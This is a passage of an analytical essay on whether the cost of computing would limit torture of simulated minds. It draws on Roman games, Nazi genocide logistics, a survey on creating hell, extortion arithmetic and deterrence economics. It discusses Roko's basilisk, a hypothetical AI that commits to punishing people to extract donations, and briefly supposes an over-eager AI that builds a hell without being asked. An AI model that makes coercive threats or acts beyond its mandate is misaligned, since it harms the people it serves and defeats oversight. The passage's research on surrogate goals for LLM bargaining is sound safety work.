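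But Roman sponsors also competed in ways that did not require more victims. They paid for famous fighters and rare animals, and Caesar gave silver equipment to the condemned criminals who fought wild beasts. The criminals were among the cheapest parts of a show. The decree let the authorities charge at most 600 sesterces for a condemned prisoner, a twenty-fifth of the highest price for a star gladiator. A mosaic in Tunisia records that a sponsor called Magerius paid 16,000 sesterces for four leopards, or 4,000 each.

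A gladiator show could even involve little killing. Streinu describes a three-day event in Claudiopolis, in what is now Turkey, with only 12 gladiators. They had won so many fights (35, 58 and 65 for three of them) that he suspects the combats were largely staged.

Larger shows did not always impress people more. After the general Pompey's extravagant games in 55 BCE, Cicero wrote to a friend that the elaborate productions had taken all the fun out of them, and that the animal hunts, though magnificent, contained nothing new. Cicero was more cultured than most spectators, and he admits that the public gaped at the display, but his boredom hints that scale alone could impress people only so much.

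Simulated victims are harder to show off than gladiators, because a computer used to torment a billion minds looks much like one used to forecast the weather. Spectators can watch only a few victims, so a ruler who wants to frighten or impress a crowd may be content with a handful. The danger is greater if rulers compete over how many victims they have, as states have competed over the size of their armies. Each extra victim would then add to a ruler's standing, even if no spectator saw it.

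In either case, the display works only if it impresses the audience, and today it would probably disgust most audiences. Livy's account of Antiochus, which Futrell includes, suggests that we can't rely on that disgust to last. The king's subjects were not used to gladiators, and at first the fights terrified them more than pleased them. He held shows often, sometimes stopping the fights at the first wounds and sometimes letting them continue to the death. Eventually his subjects came to enjoy the fights, and Antiochus, who had been paying high fees for gladiators from Rome, could find enough of them at home.

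## Do ideology and revenge override cost?

Roman sponsors got votes and prestige for their money. During the Second World War, Nazi Germany killed people whose work its own army needed, and some of its officials complained about the loss at the time. The replies are some of the best evidence on whether ideological persecutors consider such losses.

### Killing skilled workers during a war

Soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, German units began to shoot Jews in the conquered areas. Hinrich Lohse governed one of these areas, Ostland, which covered the Baltic states and part of Belarus. On 15 November he asked the Ministry for the Occupied Eastern Territories in Berlin whether it wanted him to kill all the Jews there, regardless of age, sex and economic needs such as the army's demand for skilled workers. Lohse had no moral objection and called the removal of the Jews "a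 most important task", but he thought it had to fit the needs of war production.

The ministry replied on 18 December that, in principle, "economic considerations are not to be taken into account". It knew about the cost, because Lohse had just pointed it out. Both letters appear in *Exchange Of Letters Between Reichskommissar Lohse and the Ministry*, a document collection from Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial.

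An army report on the arms industry in Ukraine, dated 2 December, described similar damage. Jews did almost all the skilled manual work in the cities, and the army was satisfied with it. But police units had shot an estimated 150,000 to 200,000 Jews, including craftsmen the army urgently needed. According to the report, reproduced in Yad Vashem's *From a Wehrmacht Report on the Extermination of the Jews*, the killers had given "no consideration" to the economy and their motive was evidently ideological.

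Labour needs did save some people for a time. In early December the army's chief quartermaster in Ostland complained that arms plants and repair workshops were losing Jewish workers they could not replace. Lohse then told the SS and police to prevent the killing of these workers. But in the same order he told officials to train local replacements as quickly as possible (Jewish Virtual Library, *Lohse Orders Halt to Killing of Jewish Skilled Workers*). Once the replacements were ready, there would be no economic reason to spare the Jewish workers. A regime short of computing power might likewise postpone a digital hell until chips were cheaper.

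The killers also expected some economic gains. The army report listed fewer mouths to feed in the cities as one result of the shootings. Before the invasion, the regime had planned to seize so much Soviet food that the local population would starve. Holocaust Denial on Trial, a website that publishes expert evidence from a libel case, quotes guidelines from May 1941 which predicted that "many tens of millions" of people in northern Russia would become superfluous and die or have to emigrate to Siberia. The state also took its victims' homes, businesses and savings, which covered part of the cost of persecuting them.

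The argument from wasted computing power isn't meant to rule out instrumental killing, such as killing for food or plunder. But hunger and greed don't explain why the police shot craftsmen whom the army wanted to keep.

### How many trains did the genocide use?

Historians estimate that trains carried up to three million Jews to their deaths between 1941 and 1944 (Gigliotti, 2009, *The Train Journey*). German armies were short of supplies for much of that time. Raul Hilberg, a pioneer of Holocaust research, concluded that the Nazis prioritized the deportations over the war effort.

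The historian Peter Hayes attributes Hilberg's conclusion to errors of method and interpretation, according to González Rittler (2020) in *Christopher R. Browning, Peter Hayes y Raul Hilberg, German Railroads, Jewish Souls*. Hayes cites another historian, David Cesarani, who wrote that the Germans never suspended a military operation to keep the deportation trains running.

Hayes also estimated that the genocide, at its height, took only two trains a day, while the German railways ran 30,000, as Eaglestone (2017) reports in *Why?*, a review of one of Hayes's books. That is one train in 15,000, or less than 0.01 per cent. This comparison counts a short local service the same as a train that crosses Europe. But even if each deportation train used as much capacity as ten ordinary ones, the share would be under 0.1 per cent, too small a waste to put an actor far behind its rivals.

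The organisers still tried to save money. Yad Vashem says they used outdated wagons, added more of them to each train and crowded more people into them. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a study by Yaron Pasher, the railway charged 4 pfennigs per person per kilometre, and half that if a train carried at least 400 people. At the lower rate, moving one person 500 kilometres cost 10 Reichsmarks. One part of the state paid this to another, so the fare does not measure what the army lost. But it does show that officials who would not let cost decide whether to kill still looked for the cheapest way to do it. The builders of a digital hell might do the same.

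The Nazis needed only a tiny share of the railway to kill on an enormous scale. According to an analysis of train records described in The Conversation, they murdered about 1.5 million Jews in 100 days of 1942, some of them in shootings outside the camps.

The ministry's letter and the railway evidence suggest different weaknesses in the economic argument. The letter shows that the ministry knew the cost and refused to consider it. If Hayes is right about the railways, the regime rarely had to choose between deportations and military transport, because the deportations needed so few trains.

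### Did persecution help to defeat Germany?

In *Holocaust versus Wehrmacht*, Pasher argues that the genocide fatally weakened the German army. He examines four defeats, at Moscow in 1941, Stalingrad in 1942–43, Kursk in 1943 and Normandy in 1944. Each came at about the same time as a wave of deportations, and he contends that diverting trains to the deportations left the army decisively short of troops and supplies.

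Robert Citino, a military historian who writes for HistoryNet, finds a similar argument convincing as a matter of common sense, because an army should concentrate everything it has on its main enemy. In the summer of 1944, Germany was losing in both the east and the west, yet it was using trains to deport the Jews of Hungary. But Citino admits it will never be easy to prove that Germany lost a battle for lack of those trains.

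Even if correct, Hayes's count doesn't disprove Pasher's claim, since an extra train is worth more during a crisis than on an average day. But the quantities make the claim hard to believe. Pasher gives the load of one wagon as 15 tons, so two trains of 30 wagons could have brought the army 900 tons a day. Citino himself writes that supplying a field army takes hundreds of thousands of tons. In a review of Pasher's *Holocaust versus Wehrmacht*, Hayes (2015) notes that historians generally consider the four defeats virtually inevitable. If so, the trains would not have prevented them.

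Losing the victims' skills probably did more damage than losing the trains. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points to the Jewish scientists who fled the Nazis and helped Germany's enemies win. The Nazis also rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", which is one reason their nuclear programme failed. These losses and the deaths of the craftsmen may have weakened Germany noticeably, though it would very likely have lost to the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain anyway.

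A computer that simulates a suffering victim could perhaps have simulated an engineer instead. The loss is therefore more like losing a craftsman than losing a train, although no victim has to be taken out of a factory. If simulated minds become the main source of labour, an ideological regime will lose a worker for every machine it assigns to punishment.

Some Nazis may not have seen the genocide as a waste. StrategyPage's reviewer cites the historian Gerhard Weinberg's argument that exterminating Europe's Jews was the purpose of the war rather than a distraction from it. If he is right, winning battles was partly a means to the genocide, and sparing Jews to help the army would have meant giving up part of what the army was fighting for.

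### Stalin's officers and North Korea's camps

During Stalin's Great Purge in the late 1930s, his secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people into confessing to invented treason, and then executed them. The victims included many of the Red Army's senior commanders, whose experience the country needed when Germany invaded a few years later.

Stalin may have thought the purge was worth it, because an able general can also lead a coup. Most of the harm fell on the army and the country, while any gain in security went to Stalin. He survived the war and ruled until his death. An economic deterrent works poorly on a ruler who can shift the losses to others.

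North Korea has paid for repression for much longer. South Koreans are now more than 20 times as wealthy as North Koreans. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats the division of Korea as almost a natural experiment, though ideology is not the only difference between the two countries. North Korea runs political prison camps with forced labour and torture, and probably spends about a quarter of its economic output on its armed forces and nuclear programme. Yet the government has held power since 1948. Poverty has not brought it down, because its weapons make foreign intervention very dangerous.

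### From killing to endless punishment

None of these governments mainly aimed to keep people suffering for as long as possible. The Nazis wanted the Jews dead, and killing them ended the expense. The most intense killing of 1942 stopped after about three months because hardly any Jews were left in the area. A digital hell would have no similar end point, and somebody would have to pay for computing power as long as it ran.

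The persecutors also believed they were protecting themselves. Nazi leaders saw the Jews as a deadly enemy, although the army report from Ukraine concluded that Jews as such posed no danger to the troops. Tormenting a simulated enemy would not remove a threat, even an imagined one. The wartime evidence therefore shows that people will accept heavy losses to destroy those they fear, but it does not show that they would pay to cause suffering that makes them no safer.

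*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* mentions systematic torture in Nazi concentration camps, Stalin's Gulag, Mao's labour camps and the Khmer Rouge's prison at Tuol Sleng. Torture served to frighten people, control them and extract information, but the suffering often seemed to exceed what those purposes required. The essay infers from this that the torturers also wanted to punish. That is plausible but hard to establish, because the excess could also come from guards who enjoyed cruelty, or from officials who overestimated how useful torture was.

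### Values that people refuse to trade

The ministry's answer to Lohse resembles what psychologists call a *sacred value*, something that people refuse to compromise on or weigh against anything else. A believer, for example, may refuse any price for a holy site and be insulted by the offer. Jerusalem's Temple Mount is sacred to both Jews and Muslims, and extremists on each side have murdered their own leaders for being willing to compromise.

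Sacred values can make people waste resources even when they have few to spare. The jihadist group ISIS fought to hold the unimportant Syrian town of Dabiq because of a prophecy that the group's final battle would take place there. ISIS's entire budget may have been about $2 billion at its peak, while the United States, which supported its opponents, spent hundreds of billions on its armed forces.

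An ordinary sadist might stop if offered enough money, because he compares cruelty with other pleasures, but a fanatic who considers it a sacred duty to punish sinners would see the offer as a bribe.

Even so, the price of computing limits what a fanatic can do. If a ruler wants a billion sinners to suffer forever but can afford to punish only a million, halving the price doubles the number of victims. Once the ruler can afford to punish all billion, a lower price adds victims only if the ruler finds more sinners, as fanatical movements tend to do.

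People can give up sacred values when the losses become extreme. Japan's wartime government treated surrender as an unthinkable disgrace. It kept fighting after it had lost its fleet and the first atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, but surrendered after the second bomb. The price of renting chips is a very mild pressure by comparison.

### How many people want a hell?

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries about eternal punishment. Its results are based on the 1,084 who met the inclusion criteria. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale: that if hell did not exist, people should create it so that all evil people suffer extremely for ever; that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain for ever; and that the participant would create such a system if they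 could.

To be counted in the main results, a participant had to agree, choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say in answer to another question that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves such pain for ever.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| People should create hell if it does not exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
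| The world should have a system of endless pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These figures are high for such an extreme view. They are also hard to reconcile with the money-burning experiments, in which very few people harmed others without provocation. But participants in those experiments decided what to do to a stranger, while survey respondents were asked about people they considered evil.

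Support for creating hell correlated modestly with sadism, at 0.25, and with agreement with several statements that measured fanaticism, at 0.26 to 0.37. One such statement was that society should always follow the participant's core principles, whether or not other people agree. A correlation of 0.25 means that differences in sadism account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in support, so many supporters are probably not especially sadistic.

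### Can the survey be trusted?

The researchers excluded almost two-thirds of the participants. To remain, people had to pass two attention checks, say that they had answered honestly and give a plausible age. Someone who said that 80 per cent of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and 60 per cent deserves endless pain was also excluded, because the total exceeded 110 per cent. In Pakistan, only 13 per cent of the sample met all these conditions.

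One reader noticed a table in which a quarter of Chinese participants said that at least 58 per cent of humanity deserves eternal unbearable pain. The researchers replied that the table included people who had failed the checks. Among those who passed, a quarter of Chinese participants put the share at 10 per cent or more. The reader answered that if so many Chinese participants had been careless, the rest might still be less careful than the Americans and Britons.

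The researchers replied that people who clicked at random would rarely meet all three conditions of the main measure, and that the results hardly changed when they put the excluded participants back. Three of the seven points on the scale counted as agreement, "Forever" was the last of 11 options, and nearly any slider position gave at least 1 per cent, so random clicking would meet all three conditions about 4 per cent of the time (3/7 × 1/11). This is well below the 11 to 25 per cent who wanted to create hell, so random clicking could explain only part of the result. However, people who habitually agree and choose the last option would meet the conditions much more often.

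The strict measure removed many inconsistent answers. In Pakistan, 51 per cent of the participants who passed the checks agreed that people should create hell. Only 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. Some of those who agreed but did not meet the other conditions may have wanted hell only as a deterrent.

Comparisons between countries are less reliable. The American and British figures for single questions come from one recruitment website, and those for the other four countries come from another. Americans on the first website were unusually secular, with 39 per cent atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 per cent on the second. Translation may also have changed the meaning of the questions.

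A more basic problem is that participants could agree without giving anything up. The researchers did not ask how much they would pay or sacrifice to keep a hell running, and suspect that some rushed through and read the question as "Evil people: Yay or boo?" Their caution is justified, and the results are better evidence that many people approve of endless punishment than that many would pay for it. However, the researchers think a sufficiently powerful AI could make carrying out a wish as quick and abstract as answering a survey, because a user would only have to say what they wanted.

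The strict measure also leaves out people who want endless pain only for a few exceptional villains, since such villains make up far less than 1 per cent of humanity. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, known for his compassionate view of human behaviour, opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy about making Hitler suffer horribly, though he is adamant that he would never want to act on it. Someone with fewer scruples would find the same fantasy easy to satisfy, because he would have to pay to simulate only one mind.

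### Religious and political reasons to build a hell

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* presents religious motives as more worrying than political ones. Hell is central to Christianity and Islam, the two largest religions, and some of their texts describe it as real, eternal and just. Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed in heaven will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked. Two sayings in an authoritative Sunni collection imply that the damned will outnumber the saved by 100 to one or 1,000 to one.

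Few believers would conclude that they should build a hell themselves. Both religions reserve judgement for God, and the researchers know of no serious theologian who has proposed a technological hell. Many Christians believe that God will eventually save everyone, or that the damned cease to exist. Sufism, an old tradition within Islam, emphasises mercy.

The essay describes three ways someone might still try to build a hell. Some fanatics might want to make scripture come true, as ISIS wanted to at Dabiq, and consider building heaven and hell an act of faith. A powerful AI that was too eager to please might build both without being asked, so that believers would find the world as their holy book described it. New technology might also inspire new religions, or persuade one powerful person that building a hell was a sacred duty. All three are speculative. They matter mainly because each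 would need only a few people with enough power, and the religious majority might be unable to stop them even if it considered the result blasphemous.

Secular ideologies could also lead people to create a hell. Most people in China and the UK are atheists or agnostics, and some participants in both countries supported eternal punishment. Officially atheist governments have also built torture systems. A future one might condemn simulated "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries" to a punishment that a religious fanatic would reserve for sinners.

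### What eternity would cost

According to the essay, advanced AI could let fanatics punish their enemies on an unprecedented scale, potentially for ever, "at relatively small cost". At present prices, the cost would be far from small. Even if enough chips existed, simulating 1% of humanity, or about 80 million victims, at $22,000 per mind-year would cost about $1.8 trillion a year, nearly as much as Russia's economic output of about $2 trillion.

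If the price fell to $220, the same hell would cost about $18 billion a year. That is still more than half of North Korea's economic output of about $30 billion, but a large country could easily afford it.

An endless sentence need not have an endless price. If computing continued to get 18 per cent cheaper every year, the total cost of running one mind for ever would be

*$22,000 × (1 + 0.82 + 0.82² + …) = $22,000 ÷ 0.18 ≈ $122,000*

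This is less than six years' cost at today's price. The cost can't keep falling forever, because every computation needs some energy. But if it stopped falling at $220 a year, a fund of about $7,300 that earned 3 per cent above inflation could pay it indefinitely.

Besides money, mass cruelty has required many people to carry it out, and AI could remove that requirement. The Nazi genocide needed policemen, guards, clerks and railway workers. The army report from Ukraine warned that the shootings were having a bad effect on the troops and brutalising the police who carried them out. An automated hell would need very few people, and they might never see a victim.

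For now, the governments most likely to ignore the cost of computing have little money. The essay lists only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly ruled by fanatical ideologies, and together they produce about 0.5 per cent of the world's economic output. However, the Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded, and the party gained control of one of the world's largest economies in about half that time.

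## When does cruelty pay for itself?

Instrumental cruelty, which is used to get something else, could bring in enough money or obedience to justify the cost of computing. A fanatic who builds a digital hell because he thinks sinners deserve it gets nothing back except their suffering.

The best-known debate about this is over Roko's basilisk. In July 2010, a Less Wrong user called Roko suggested that a benevolent future superintelligence might have committed itself to punishing people from its past who knew about threats to humanity's survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. Anyone who expected the punishment would give more, so the AI would be more likely to exist. Roko thought this was a reason never to build such an AI. The name refers to a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because the AI would supposedly target people who had thought about it.

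The standard reply to Roko's basilisk is that the AI would see the torture as a waste of resources. This is probably the most famous use of the opportunity-cost argument. By the time the AI exists, people have either donated or not, and torturing them can't change that. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in 2014, when he called the lack of incentive to follow through on the threat the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk.

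### Why anyone would carry out a costly threat

The reply assumes that the AI decides whether to punish only after the donors have made their choice. LessWrong explains Roko's reasoning with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives first, but she can read the program that Bob will run. Under that program, Bob will treat her well if she leaves him a large sum of money and badly if she does not. Alice therefore has a reason to pay before Bob exists. If Bob considered only what his actions would cause, he would not punish her. Alice could see that in his program and keep her money, so Bob gains from being an agent who punishes even at a loss.

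Even without this strange arrangement, an ordinary extortionist who threatens many people in turn may carry out one threat at a loss so that the next target believes him.

Suppose a threat brings in 100 if the target obeys and costs 5 to carry out if the target refuses. If targets obey with probability *q*, the average profit per threat is

*100q − 5(1 − q)*

The threatener's average gain is positive when *q*, the share of targets that obey, is above 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent. If one target in ten obeys, the threatener gains 5.5 per threat on average, although it has to carry out nine threats in ten.

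For example, someone could demand $440,000 and threaten to make one simulated mind suffer for a year, at a cost of $22,000. If that cost fell to $220, the threat would be profitable even if only one target in 2,000 obeyed.

| Cost of carrying out the threat | Lowest rate of obedience at which threats break even | Threats carried out per success at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 2 |
| 5 | 4.8% | 20 |
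| 0.05 | 0.05% | 2,000 |

The last column is the worrying one because, when compute is cheap, an extortionist can afford to carry out thousands of threats for every one that works. If compute is expensive, he soon has to stop when most people refuse him.

The target must also care about the victim. A threat to torment a simulated stranger would not sway a selfish target, but it might sway a charity or government that takes digital suffering seriously. A threat to torment a copy of someone's child might sway almost anyone.

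A sadist's threat is credible if he enjoys the suffering enough to justify the cost of simulating it. But he also has to convince the target that he will leave the victim alone if he is paid, and a target who knows what he enjoys has little reason to believe him.

### What happens if the target never pays

If a target always refuses and the threatener knows this, *q* is zero and each threat he carries out loses him 5, so he has no reason to make one. Yudkowsky argued that a well-designed Alice would commit to resisting Bob's blackmail but still accept deals that benefit both sides, such as ordinary contracts.

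The target can also obey sometimes, as long as threats remain unprofitable. Yudkowsky's example, which *Roko's basilisk* quotes, is the ultimatum game, in which two players get nothing unless they agree how to divide a sum of money. He thinks $5 is a fair share for the other player, who demands $6. Yudkowsky would accept the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player would get slightly less than $5 on average and gain nothing by demanding more. In the extortion example, a target could likewise obey up to 4.8 per cent of the time without making threats profitable. If carrying them out cost only 0.05, the limit would be 0.05 per cent.

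Refusal works less well when the threatener doesn't know about it or has already committed. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that each build a successor that will always demand 60 per cent of a resource. If each AI needs time to check what the other has done, both may commit before they discover that their demands are incompatible. Even capable agents might get into such a race if they were in a hurry, and so might human governments with AI advisers, though Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who "act like idiots" would.

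As for the basilisk itself, Yudkowsky raised a second objection that seems to me stronger than the one about waste.

The AI would do best if people believed in the punishment without the AI using any resources to carry it out. It has a reason to follow through on a threat only if the target can tell a real commitment from a bluff, and Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth knew enough to do that. This protects humans from the basilisk but may not protect AIs from each other. DiGiovanni thinks powerful AIs might be able to make credible commitments, for example by creating agents that must follow instructions others can inspect.

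### Severe punishment as a cheap deterrent

Rulers use threats too, mostly against their own subjects. Becker (1968), who also analysed prejudiced employers, worked out in *Crime and Punishment* when harsh punishment saves money. He adds up three costs of crime to a society: the damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. He then looks for the probability of conviction, *p*, and the severity of punishment, *f*, that minimise the total.

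Suppose tax evaders face a 50 per cent chance of losing $2,000. Their expected loss is $1,000. It is still $1,000 if the chance is 1 per cent and the penalty is $100,000, but the state needs far fewer inspectors. If offenders care only about the expected loss, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and punish the few who are caught extremely harshly. If offenders dislike risk, a rare, severe penalty deters them more than a likelier, smaller one with the same expected loss.

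Becker suggests that this saving explains why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh penalties with low conviction rates. Hiring more police cost money, so governments were under constant political pressure to rely on harsh penalties instead.

Imprisonment costs society much more than the prisoner loses, because society must also pay for guards, buildings and food. Becker reckons that torture costs society little beyond the harm to the victim. He counts that harm as a social cost, but a ruler who ignores it would consider torture almost free.

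Simulated punishment could be cheaper still, and it could last longer than a human life. A ruler with 1,000 dissidents a year might spend $100 million on secret police who catch 100 of them. If he sentences a copy of each prisoner to ten years of torment, the total is 1,000 mind-years, which costs $22 million at $22,000 per mind-year. If he cuts the police budget to $10 million, catches only ten dissidents and sentences each copy to 100 years, the simulation costs the same and he saves $90 million on police.

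In this example the total suffering stays the same. But people may not see 100 years of torment as ten times as bad as ten years, in which case the ruler has to lengthen the sentences further to frighten them as much. At $220 per mind-year, he could sentence each of the ten copies to 10,000 years for the same $22 million, causing a hundred times as much suffering.

### Why harsher punishment may not work

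Harsher punishment may deter people much less than Becker's simplest case implies. He reports that people with judicial experience commonly think the chance of conviction matters more than the punishment. Early studies by Smigel and Ehrlich of seven serious crimes in American states mostly supported this view. The studies found that a 10 per cent increase in either the probability or the severity of punishment generally reduced crime by less than 10 per cent.

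Becker explains this by saying that offenders tend to like risk, so a small chance of a terrible punishment deters them less than a large chance of a mild one. If so, catching very few offenders and punishing them terribly is no longer the cheapest policy. A ruler with cheap computers might then get more obedience by using them for surveillance than for torment.

Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when penalties are harsh. A dictator who automated his courts would remove that check on his cruelty, but he would still have a reason to keep some punishments mild. If distributing a leaflet brings the same endless torment as planting a bomb, someone who has already distributed a leaflet faces no extra punishment for planting a bomb.

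Another weakness of simulated punishment is that the victim is a copy. A dissident who does not think of the copy as himself may not fear for it, although he might still dread someone just like him suffering. Deterrence also depends on what people believe, so a convincing fake would work as well as a real victim.

### Human sacrifice and the power of chiefs

There is some historical evidence that public cruelty has helped rulers. According to the *social control hypothesis*, human sacrifice helped preserve political authority and class divisions by making them seem legitimate. Joseph Watts and colleagues tested this idea in *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (2016) by studying 93 traditional Austronesian cultures, whose ancestors spread from Taiwan as far as Madagascar, New Zealand and Rapa Nui (Easter Island).

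R&D World reports that 67 per cent of the highly stratified societies practised sacrifice. The victims were often people who had fallen out of favour with the elite, and Watts suggested that religion gave rulers a supernatural justification for punishing them.

A simple count of cultures can mislead because related cultures are not independent cases. If two neighbouring islands both have powerful chiefs and human sacrifice, they may have inherited both from the same ancestors. Watts and colleagues therefore used a family tree of the cultures to estimate the order in which sacrifice and class divisions appeared or disappeared. They concluded that societies with sacrifice were more likely to develop strong hierarchies and less likely to return to equality. Watts told The Christian Science Monitor that the evidence for this was strong (*Did human sacrifice create social stratification?*).

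Scientific American warns against overgeneralising from any study of this kind. The changes happened long ago, and the researchers had to infer them from what later observers recorded. Something else, such as frequent war, could have encouraged both sacrifice and powerful chiefs. A third of the highly stratified societies did not practise sacrifice, so it was not essential. *The Dark Side of Religion* (Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, 2016) nevertheless credits sacrifice with "a central role" in keeping elites in power, which is a stronger claim than a statistical reconstruction can support.

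The study also measured whether hierarchies lasted, not whether societies with sacrifice conquered or outgrew their neighbours. Sacrifice could have kept a chief in power and still weakened his island. But a ruler who cares mainly about his own position may benefit from cruelty that weakens his country, as Stalin perhaps did when he purged his officers.

### Making threats harmless

If threats can benefit the threatener, one way to limit the damage is to change what the threatener does when the target refuses. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces this idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it *surrogate goals* a year later.

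Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a case in which Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She therefore changes her own goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If this works, Bob threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out his threat, he makes a useless ball of metal and she is still alive.

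The same trick could work for simulated suffering. An AI that cares about digital minds could adopt the goal of stopping a threatener from running a certain meaningless calculation. Running that calculation for a year would use as much of the threatener's compute as running a suffering mind for a year, but there would be no victim.

Baumann lists several conditions for the new goal. It must not distract the agent in ordinary life, so he chose an object that almost never occurs. The threatener must believe the agent really has the goal. Threats against it should be about as attractive as threats against the original goal. If they are less attractive, the threatener will threaten the original goal instead, and if they are more attractive, the agent will face more extortion than before.

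These conditions can conflict. Baumann points out in a later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, that people infer what an agent wants from what it does. If an agent never spends anything on preventing platinum spheres, others have little reason to believe it cares about them. A threatener may also know something about its own costs that the agent does not. For example, it may already have a simulation of a victim, which would make the real threat easier to carry out than the agent expected.

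AI models can at least learn to treat surrogate threats like ordinary ones. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a language model's user. Each had an ordinary version, such as a threat to spend $100 on negative advertising, and a surrogate version, in which the threatener would burn the $100. They aimed to make the model give in equally often to both.

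Telling the model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better, and so did using three separate prompts. With these prompts, the model first checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally makes a decision about the rewritten version. The third prompt leaves out the original threat, so the model cannot treat it less seriously than an ordinary one.

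The researchers also tested whether models would start preventing money from being burned when nobody was making a threat. The three-prompt method changed their decisions by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and newer ones may do better. The experiment tested only how the target responds, so it remains unclear whether a real extortionist would switch to the harmless threat.

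Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents bargain that makes everyone better off, whatever they would have done before. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If neither swerves, each loses 9. The players can instead agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and commit to actions and payments that depend on what they both wrote. Their incentives stay the same, so they should choose as they would have before, but if both write "dare", each loses only 2.

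DiGiovanni mentions another version, in which two sides accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. That would save real lives, but the simulation would create new victims if its soldiers were detailed enough to suffer.

He also warns that agents who expect conflict to be less harmful may make higher demands, so others might refuse to take part. Similarly, a target who knows that refusing will only produce a platinum sphere may refuse more often. The extortionist would then earn less and might return to real victims.

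None of this helps against a sadist, who wants the suffering itself. A harmless threat, such as one to create a platinum sphere, would satisfy only someone who wants money and would get the same amount either way.

### What competition would favour

Competition may therefore favour instrumental cruelty while slowly eliminating gratuitous cruelty. In the growth formula used earlier, an actor that spends part of its returns on gratuitous cruelty falls behind its rival. The same formula, with the sign reversed, applies to an actor that adds 1 per cent to its returns through successful threats. That actor is 7 per cent larger than its rival once the rival has grown 1,000-fold, and twice as large once the rival has grown 10^30-fold.

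This assumes that extortion remains profitable and that nobody retaliates. In practice, victims may join forces against an extortionist or avoid dealing with him. Targets also compete with one another. Those who always give in lose 100 each time, so they fall behind those known to refuse, and as they become rarer, threats bring in less.

How few targets must pay before extortion stops depends on the price of compute. If carrying out a threat costs 5, extortion stops when fewer than one target in 21 pays. If it costs 0.05, one paying target in 2,000 can cover the cost of tormenting the simulated victims used to threaten the other 1,999.

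## Could imitations or bans prevent cheap cruelty?

An extortionist who only wants money may be content to threaten something that can't suffer, such as a platinum sphere. Some people who would pay for cruelty might also accept a substitute, because they only want the look or thrill of it. A studio that can provide that thrill using characters that feel nothing should win these customers if it charges less than a studio that uses real victims. Cheap computing would then mostly produce convincing acting, with very little suffering.

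*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) suggests a substitute that would take even fewer resources. It proposes that advanced civilisations might never simulate their ancestors because they may see recreation as a very inefficient way to get pleasure, when stimulating the brain's reward centres directly would take far fewer resources. A sadist who only wanted a pleasant feeling could then get it without a victim or an imitation of one.

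Bostrom offers this as speculation and acknowledges that almost everyone with enough resources would have to lose the desire to run such simulations, although many people today would run one if they could afford to. People also seldom treat pleasures as interchangeable. For example, football fans still go to matches even though drugs that cause pleasure have existed for centuries.

### Who would accept an imitation?

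In the comments on his post about the Eudaimonians and the Locusts, Shulman predicted that opposition to cruelty would keep growing, with help from technology. Meat grown without animals would make it easier to give up factory farming, and "perfect actor" programs could enjoy acting as if they were in pain.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment. Under their proposal, well-off digital actors could still play characters in pain, as human actors do. Programs that mimic suffering without being conscious would also be acceptable, if they are possible. The proposal would rule out a kind of method acting in which a digital actor imagines its character in so much detail that the character becomes a mind and suffers, even though the actor feels fine.

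People who want entertainment are the easiest to satisfy with imitations, since film audiences enjoy death scenes even though they know the actor isn't dying. A ruler who uses cruelty for display needs only an audience that believes the victims are real or admires the production. But if he wants to show how much he can afford to waste, being caught with a cheap fake would embarrass him.

A sadist, in the sense used here, wants someone to suffer, so he would accept an imitation only if he didn't know it was one. Sadists may often be fooled this way. The students who enjoyed feeding bugs into a grinder did not know that the bugs were unharmed. Most buyers of simulated suffering could not check whether a program feels anything, so a dishonest seller could promise real pain and deliver the cheapest program that imitates it. A sadist who ran a copy of a scanned human brain on his own computer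 would be harder to cheat.

Revenge and retribution also require a real victim, because a performance by a contented actor punishes nobody.

### Would an imitation be cheaper?

A perfect actor is a mind with skills that a victim does not need, so it probably costs at least as much to run as the character it plays. A studio would therefore have no financial reason to prefer actors to victims. It would need another reason, such as a law, its own conscience or customers who are uncomfortable with cruelty.

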